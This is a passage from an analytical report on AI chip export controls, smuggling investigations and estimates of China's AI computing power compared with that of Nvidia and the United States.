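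Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting one system across several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule counts "linked data centres" together if they share resources and balance work as a single system. The firm expects companies to dispute both the threshold and the way sites are combined. The rule also applies when a data centre changes customers after buying its chips, and when another manufacturer has already built the American chips into its own servers.

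Data centres that were already above the limit before the rule appeared have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". This mainly affects their future purchases, so it matters much more to a cloud company that has to replace its chips every few years than to an operator that plans to buy no more American chips. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of the government's statements about the legality of earlier rentals could be challenged.

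Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos to show a user, are exempt. Online shops and social media companies run them on the same chips that train language models. An operator that relies on the exemption needs to know who owns its customer and also what the customer is computing, which is hard to check from outside.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion to China. American companies' own data centres there are exempt if the exporter files reports. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore expand more easily than a Malaysian one. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list, and BIS threatens import restrictions and tighter controls against governments that tolerate evasion.

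The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to bring remote access into line with controls on physical shipments. Unusually, the announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, although BIS is part of the Commerce Department. On 17 November, China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

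The rule may deprive Chinese laboratories of more computing power than the end of H200 shipments did, since those shipments had barely begun, but nobody has published a reliable total for the chips the laboratories rent abroad. The rule's effect also depends on how many licences BIS grants, because case-by-case review can lead to approval, as it did for hundreds of thousands of H200s.

### Smuggling and the Megaspeed investigation

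Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). His position had changed since 2025, when he said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. Huang had resigned as chief executive in November 2026, although his written statement to the committee lists him as chief executive.

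Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that bought Nvidia chips. Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company a month later. Nvidia calls this voluntary because Megaspeed was not on the Entity List and the government had sent no "is informed" letter about it. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that members of both parties now want to know why officials who had suspicions never issued a formal warning. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee, has ordered the Commerce Department to preserve its records and asked for a list of all "is informed" letters since January 2025.

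Huang's account of Megaspeed shifted within three days. In a statement prepared for a closed House interview on 1 December, he wrote that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that by the end of the 11-hour interview Huang had agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted. The committee's Republicans said Huang could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made or why it had stopped selling. Huang told the Senate only that he "did not believe" Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia was still investigating (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

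The investigation has not yet proved that Megaspeed sent chips to China or that Nvidia knew of any diversion. US officials also suspect Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, of spying for China. She had a personal relationship with Jensen Huang but is not related to him. He says he did not believe she was a spy and gave her no confidential information. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of having "repeatedly lied" to justify sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). No court has ruled on this political accusation.

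The smuggling established in court is on a much smaller scale than the estimates suggest. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,300 chips.

Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025 is more than a hundred times as large, though very uncertain. A banner headline on The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* alleges that Jensen Huang's ties to Alice Huang enabled more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. If all of that money was spent on chips at $35,000 each, it bought about 200,000, which would fit within Epoch AI's estimate but not confirm it. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range, 290,000,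 is about three times the number of H200s that Nvidia appears to have delivered under licence.

### The AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts

Both of these bills are in the same defence bill drafts as the MATCH Act, and neither was law as of 9 December 2026.

The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review individual chip sales. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in December 2025, and his committee approved it in January by 42 votes to 2. As introduced, it treats advanced AI chips somewhat like weapons. The government would have to notify Congress before licensing a sale to China or another adversary, and Congress would then have 30 days to block the sale by joint resolution. The president could veto the resolution, so Congress would often need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to stop a sale he wanted. Earlier notice might still have changed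 the H200 policy. The public learned of the 879,868 approved chips only when Mast's committee released the records, almost six months after the last licence they cover.

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to combat smuggling. Under the original text, advanced chips would need a way of verifying their location within six months of the bill becoming law, and sellers would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted.

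One way to verify a location is to measure delay. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a cryptographic signature that only it can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, so if the reply takes t seconds to come back,

distance ≤ 200,000 × t ÷ 2 kilometres.

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it must be less than 500 km away and therefore not in China. A slow reply proves much less, because network congestion could also cause it. The method also does not show who is using the chip, so it would help against smuggling but not against unlicensed rentals.

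Nvidia has developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, and Huang told the Senate that no company could stop smuggling alone. Legally required tracking could make American chips harder to sell in China. Beijing cited the proposal in objecting to Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, before Congress had passed any tracking requirement.

### The argument over selling chips to China

Huang argues that the United States benefits most when the world builds its AI on American technology. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". Supporters of this view expect sales to keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's CUDA programming platform, deprive Huawei of customers and help pay for American research. Opponents think the chips give China computing power it cannot make for itself.

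The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, has estimated the effect of selling China 3 million H200s. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, which come to about 860,000 H100-equivalents. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so the sale would provide roughly three and a half times as much computing power as Huawei's entire output for the year. Each H200 also has six stacks of HBM3E memory, so China would receive 18 million stacks of a type that its own industry can barely produce. Memory limits Huawei's output, so an H200 is worth more to China than its arithmetic speed suggests.

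Three million is far more than China has received, and probably more than the January rule allows. Under that rule, Nvidia would first have to ship 6 million H200s to users in the United States, more than all the AI chips Epoch AI expects it to sell worldwide in 2026. The figure is still a fair measure of demand, since companies applied to send 3.4 million chips. Nvidia argues that the United States can sell to China and stay ahead. Huang told the Senate that the United States should have the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country. The cap in the January rule follows the same principle, but it protects only the American lead. China could fall further behind the United States and still train much stronger models than it could without the chips.

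The claim about research funding is weak. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia spent $12.9 billion on research and made a net profit of $72.9 billion, so a lack of money was not limiting its research. While memory and packaging are scarce, sales to China also add less revenue than they appear to, because Nvidia could use the same supplies in chips for other customers.

The argument about dependence has better evidence, because leading Chinese laboratories still train mostly on Nvidia chips, and developers who cannot get those chips help Huawei improve its software.

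But China will depend on American chips only if it is willing to buy them, and Beijing has rationed the H200, much as it discouraged purchases of the H20. It seems to take Huang's argument seriously, since it has given up computing power to protect the market for Chinese chips, even though its companies wanted that power. It has made exceptions for ByteDance and Tencent, which suggests that the shortage is serious.

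Sales to China would not take many customers from Huawei at present either, because Huawei already has more demand than it can meet. If a Chinese company buys 10,000 H200s, another will probably buy the Ascends the first would have bought, and China ends up with both. For now, the opponents of sales have the stronger case. Their case would weaken if CXMT's expansion eases the memory shortage by 2028, as Epoch AI expects. Huawei might then have chips to spare, and each H200 sold in China could take an order from it.

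## How much AI computing power each supply chain delivers

If CXMT makes more memory, Huawei can finish more chips. How much computing power that adds also depends on the speed of each chip.

### The three limits

The scarcest of three inputs sets the number of chips a company can finish:

chips = the smallest of (good dies ÷ dies per chip), (usable memory ÷ memory per chip) and (packaging capacity)

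computing power = chips × performance per chip

If the Ascend 950DT uses only Chinese HBM, memory supply would limit production in 2026 to 240,000 chips, by Epoch AI's estimate. Die production and packaging appear to allow more. If SMIC sets aside 5% of its roughly 60,000 advanced wafers a month for this chip and gets about 85 good dies from each, it would make 3.1 million dies a year, enough for 1.5 million chips with two dies each. Packaging capacity is harder to estimate. TSMC packages 5.9 million chips a year for Nvidia alone, so if SJ Semiconductor has the reported tenth of TSMC's capacity, it could package about 600,000.

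Memory therefore limits production of the 950DT to 240,000 units. Each is equivalent to about half an H100, so together they provide roughly 120,000 H100-equivalents. This result would hold even if the estimate of processor dies were six times too high.

Phone-type, stockpiled and smuggled memory raise the expected total for 2026 to 1.5 million Ascend chips of all types. The stockpile should run out during the year, and Huawei will then depend on Chinese and smuggled memory.

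### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

These figures come from an Epoch AI study of Huawei's roadmap. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarised the study in September. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips provide as much computing power as 23 million H100s, because most are from its newest generations. Huawei's 1.5 million chips provide as much as 880,000 H100s, or 3.8% of Nvidia's total. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favourable to Huawei, the figure is only 6%. About 40% of Huawei's computing power comes from chips that use foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

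Epoch AI also modelled what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It took SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers memory makers devote to HBM, subtracted the defective output, and gave Huawei most of CXMT's supply. In the model, Nvidia gets 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% in 2028. The model assumes that memory makers reach the estimated wafer rates only at the end of each year, and that it takes five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing a chip. Together, these assumptions cut the estimate of Huawei's 2026 output by three quarters.

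Nvidia's lead in this model is the product of two ratios:

lead in computing power = lead in usable HBM × lead in computing power per gigabyte

| Year | Nvidia's lead in usable HBM | Lead in computing power per gigabyte | Lead in total computing power | Lead in total memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73× | 2.7× | about 200× | 71× |
| 2028 | 11× | 9× | about 100× | 32× |

In 2028, Huawei is projected to produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia, or just under 1 million H100-equivalents against nearly 100 million. This ratio comes from multiplying the gap in memory by the gap in computing power per gigabyte (11 × 9 = 99). The memory gap narrows because CXMT builds more capacity and improves its yields, while the gap per gigabyte widens because Nvidia's chips gain speed much faster than Huawei's. Huawei presented an accelerated roadmap a week before Somala and Bye's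 summary, but doubling the speed of every Ascend chip in 2028 would raise its output only to 2% of Nvidia's.

If Huawei also smuggled ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese makers that year, it would have 11 times the memory, and its output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible, since the memory would cost over $40 billion even at a low price of $15 per gigabyte. But the case isolates the effect of chip performance, because Huawei would have as much usable HBM as Nvidia and still produce far less computing power.

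SMIC might also struggle to supply the dies. The Ascend 960 is about twice as fast as the 950 but uses the same manufacturing process, so it probably needs about twice as much silicon, or four of the 950's dies. Eleven million such chips would require 44 million good dies. At 85 good dies per wafer and a packaging yield of 80%, SMIC would have to process about 54,000 wafers a month for Huawei, two-thirds of the advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2027.

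The memory shortage therefore matters most in 2026, and the speed of each chip matters more by 2028. Epoch AI also made a rougher calculation for 2030, assuming 18 times as many Chinese HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12–18 million H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

### Why other estimates differ

Former White House official Chris McGuire made a similar comparison in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025. He multiplied the chip speeds in Huawei's and Nvidia's roadmaps by assumed production. In his high case, Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, but the total computing power of its chips still falls from 5% of Nvidia's to 4% and then 2%. His median case halves Huawei's production.

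| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei's AI chips | Compared with | Huawei's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all memory sources | 1.5 million | Nvidia | 3.8% |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 240,000 | Nvidia | 0.5% |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million | Nvidia | 4% |
| McGuire, median case | 1 million | Nvidia | about 2% |
| Institute for Progress | – | United States | 1–2% |

Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about 800,000 chips in 2025. This matches McGuire's high case, which was twice the largest public estimate he knew of. Stockpiled and smuggled parts apparently let Huawei make more chips than most analysts expected. For 2026, Epoch AI's figure is halfway between McGuire's two cases.

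McGuire and Epoch AI also measure speed differently. McGuire uses total processing performance, which makes Nvidia's B300 equal to up to 3.8 H100s because it counts the chip's fast 4-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI compares 8-bit speeds, which makes a B300 equal to 2.5 H100s. For the same number of chips, McGuire's method therefore gives Huawei a smaller share.

Some SemiAnalysis estimates seem to conflict because they count different things. For 2025, McGuire cites the firm's estimate of 1.5 million Ascend dies but only 200,000–300,000 finished chips, whereas Patel and colleagues forecast shipments of 805,000 chips. The lower chip count is close to their 2026 forecast for chips made with Chinese memory alone, while the 805,000 figure includes chips made with stockpiled HBM.

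The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates Huawei's production at 62,000–160,000 B300-equivalents and total American production at 6.89 million, according to the Hudson Institute. If each B300 counts as 2.5 H100s, Huawei's range is 155,000–400,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate. The lower end is close to what Epoch AI expects from Chinese HBM alone.

### China's four sources of computing power

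In addition to annual production, Chinese developers have foreign chips from earlier years and rent more abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence range of 1.8–4.8 million. The estimate predates the H200 deliveries that began in August 2026.

| Source | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of total |
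|---|---|---|---|
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |

The Chinese supply chain has produced less than the first row suggests. Huawei's 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs account for more than three-quarters of that row. They contain about 1.9 million dies, and TSMC made more than 2.9 million dies for Huawei, enough for all of these chips. McGuire thinks it possible that SMIC made few or none of the dies. Much of the chips' memory is Korean. Other Chinese designers contribute much less. Alibaba's T-Head has sold an estimated 470,000 chips, but they are so slow that they amount to only 70,500 H100-equivalents.

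H100-equivalents understate the capacity of China's legal imports to serve users. Half of that row comes from about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100s but have the memory bandwidth of about 1.8 million. China is therefore much better supplied for running models than for training them.

Estimates of smuggling change as new cases emerge. ChinaTalk made its estimate by assigning ranges to the uncertain quantities and drawing 200,000 random combinations of values from them. Its median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of an alleged plot by executives of the American server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China.

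*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a much higher estimate, that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 GW have reached China. Assuming 1.4 kW per H100, including the server and cooling, that is about 1.1 million H100s, and more computing power if many of the chips are newer. Its public evidence comes from customs data. Servers that reach China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000–450,000 on average, which is typical of AI servers, and the suspicious trade was worth at least $11 billion in 2026. If each server cost $400,000 and held eight chips, that would be 220,000 chips. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, so these data support large-scale smuggling but don't establish the higher total, which is also based on private sources.

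Rented capacity is the least certain of the four. ChinaTalk added up known projects, such as ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Malaysia, and allowed for undiscovered ones. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives bounds of 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents and thinks the true figure is near the lower bound. In October 2026, ServerNews reported a forecast that China's rented capacity would grow from about 1 million in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The American rule on remote access, published in November 2026, could prevent much of that growth.

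The rented chips' distance from China probably should not prevent Chinese companies from using them for large training runs. A reader made this point in response to ChinaTalk, which doubts that such runs are possible because signals take too long to travel. During training, chips mainly exchange data with others in the same building, and a developer in Beijing only has to send in the data and retrieve the finished model. Delays would matter if a developer had to combine chips in several countries. China's restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a larger obstacle.

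A companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, starts from the computing that Chinese models need and also reaches 2.8 million H100-equivalents. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the total depends on an assumed rate of use. The article finds a minimum of 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumes that China uses only 20% of its total capacity at any time. Assuming 40% would halve the estimate to 1.4 million.

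According to a Chinese government speech that a ChinaTalk reader found, the country had 1,590,000 petaflops of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals the capacity of 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China.

ChinaTalk's total for China is about an eighth of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. Dan Wang, who studies China at Stanford's Hoover Institution, writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States has roughly seven times China's capacity. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives a ratio of nine to one. A difference this large could be explained by whether China's total includes rented chips. By ChinaTalk's figures, the rest of the world has six times as much computing power as China if rented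 chips count as Chinese, and ten times as much if they don't.

These ratios are much smaller than Nvidia's 26-fold lead over Huawei in annual output, because China has acquired so many foreign chips. If it could get no more, its share of the world's computing power would shrink quickly, since Nvidia's output in 2026 alone exceeds the 20 million that ChinaTalk uses as the world total.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

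The largest training runs need many chips in one place, so the size of individual data centres matters as well as the national total. In November 2026, Cottier and Bye examined Huawei's data centre campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They identified the cooling towers and chillers in satellite images, estimated how much heat these could remove, and used that to work out how much computing equipment the buildings could support. They left out one zone whose buildings had too little cooling for AI servers.

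The remaining four buildings could support 286 MW. Moving fans and water vapour in the images suggested that three were already running. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei had filled them with chips it sold about four months earlier. That gives about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000–141,000.

Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much, or roughly 1.1 million. That is about 40% of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total computing power, including rented chips.

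Horinger is also growing more slowly than the leading American sites. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest that month was a Google site with about 80,000 H100-equivalents, which Horinger matched two years later. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 104,000 by the end of 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028. It would then still have less computing power than an American data centre had three years earlier, in February 2025, when that site reached 200,000.

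Cottier and Bye think Horinger had received 11% of all Ascend 910Cs by August, and they found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. China's chips are therefore spread over many sites. Parrack considers whether China could offset the American lead by pooling its chips while American companies keep theirs apart. ChinaTalk counts about 900,000 H100-equivalents from Chinese designers, so even if China could connect them all, they would provide less computing power than Colossus 2. Adding all the imported and smuggled chips would double the total, but developers would have to make several incompatible types of chip work on the same model.

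### Training models and serving users

According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to computing power its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 paper on its V3.2 model. A developer with too few chips has to choose between answering its users and training its next model. ChinaTalk's minimum estimate, calculated from demand, has about 430,000 H100-equivalents serving users and 128,000 training models.

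Ascend chips are easier to use for serving users than for training models. DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. They would add computing power equal to 81,000 H100s, as much as Horinger has now, and memory bandwidth equal to about 190,000 H100s. If DeepSeek moves its users to these chips, it can keep more of its Nvidia chips for training.

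The newest Chinese models show signs of training on restricted Nvidia hardware. Training starts from random numbers, and the exact numbers can depend on the type of chip that generates them. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, Will DePue recovered traces of these numbers from published models and searched for hardware that would reproduce them. Six models released by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group since April 2026 matched Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and earlier models from the same companies matched the older Hopper generation. DePue confirmed the match on real Blackwell chips for two of the six.

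This is strong evidence that Blackwell chips created the starting values, and they probably also did the training. The evidence does not show where the chips were. The companies could have rented them abroad, which American rules still broadly allowed when these models came out.

Training on Chinese chips is possible, though less common. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Such a cluster would have ample raw speed, equal to 38,000 H100s if its accelerators were as fast as the 910C. Training DeepSeek's V3 took 2.8 million hours of H800 time, which a cluster of that size could provide in about three days at the same efficiency. The difficulty is keeping tens of thousands of chips busy and free of errors for the whole run, which DeepSeek could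 not do when it tried to train R2 on Ascends.

The shortage of computing power also influences the kind of models Chinese developers build. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, by Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing AI models, links the shortage to models that need less computing and to a growing number designed for Chinese chips. Many are "open-weight", so anyone can download and run them, and foreign companies that do so supply the chips to serve their own users. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) points out that American computing infrastructure helps Chinese models spread in this way. China's own computing power therefore limits what its developers can train more than how widely people use their models.

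### The gap between leading models

Wang estimates that American laboratories are six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a gap of up to nine months and attributes it to export controls, the immaturity of Chinese chips, and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

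This is a smaller gap than the difference in computing power would suggest. McGuire writes that the computing power used to train leading models has grown 4.2-fold a year. If Chinese developers had a seventh of the computing power for training and used it equally well, they would be

ln 7 ÷ ln 4.2 = 1.36 years

behind, or about 16 months. At a ninth, the delay would be 18 months. A gap of six to nine months corresponds to only two or three times less computing power.

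Several things could account for the difference. The national totals include chips that run models for users, and several competing laboratories split the American lead in computing power. Chinese developers can also learn from published research and from American models' answers. This helps them catch up, but would help less if they then had to find new improvements themselves. Parrack argues that computing power helps with finding improvements because a laboratory with more of it can run more experiments at once and more copies of an AI that does research.

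### Electricity, software and efficiency

Many people object that the United States may lack the electricity to run its chips. *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026) puts China's generating capacity at about 3,400 GW, two and a half times the American total, and cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that the United States will be 47 GW short by 2028. Tian and Wen also think China's power construction could help it narrow the gap (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, 2026).

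China already has far more electricity than its AI chips can use. Horinger needs about 1.5 kW for each Ascend chip, including the rest of the server. At that rate, Huawei's entire 2026 output would use 2.3 GW. China added 370 GW of generating capacity in 2024, which would supply more than 70 GW on average even if solar and wind farms produced only a fifth of their maximum.

The power shortage could delay new data centres in the United States and leave some chips idle. But even if half of Nvidia's 2028 output had no power, the other half would still be about 50 times what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM. Nvidia's customers could also install chips in other countries. DIGITIMES's *In US-China AI data center race, America's 118 GW capacity forecast* (2026) accounts for the American construction boom and forecasts that the United States will keep a substantial lead in data-centre capacity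 through 2030.

H100-equivalents don't account for software differences, so they currently overstate Huawei's output. If the 910C delivers 60% of an H100's performance, as DeepSeek found, instead of the 76% on paper, and other Ascends lose as much, Huawei's output in 2026 falls from 880,000 to about 700,000 H100-equivalents, and from 3.8% to 3% of Nvidia's. Better software could recover that loss, and could add more if it lets Huawei's large systems run some models especially well. But even after recovering the loss, Huawei would need a further 26-fold improvement to match Nvidia.

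Efficiency is the best of the three objections, because learning to train a model with a third of the computing power would help Chinese developers as much as tripling their chip supply. But they publish many of their methods, and American laboratories can apply them to several times as many chips. An improvement changes the two countries' relative position only while one side keeps it secret, or if it suits one side's hardware better. For example, a method that needs less memory bandwidth would let Huawei make better use of the phone-type memory in its 950PR, though Epoch AI notes that it would also relieve Nvidia's memory shortage.
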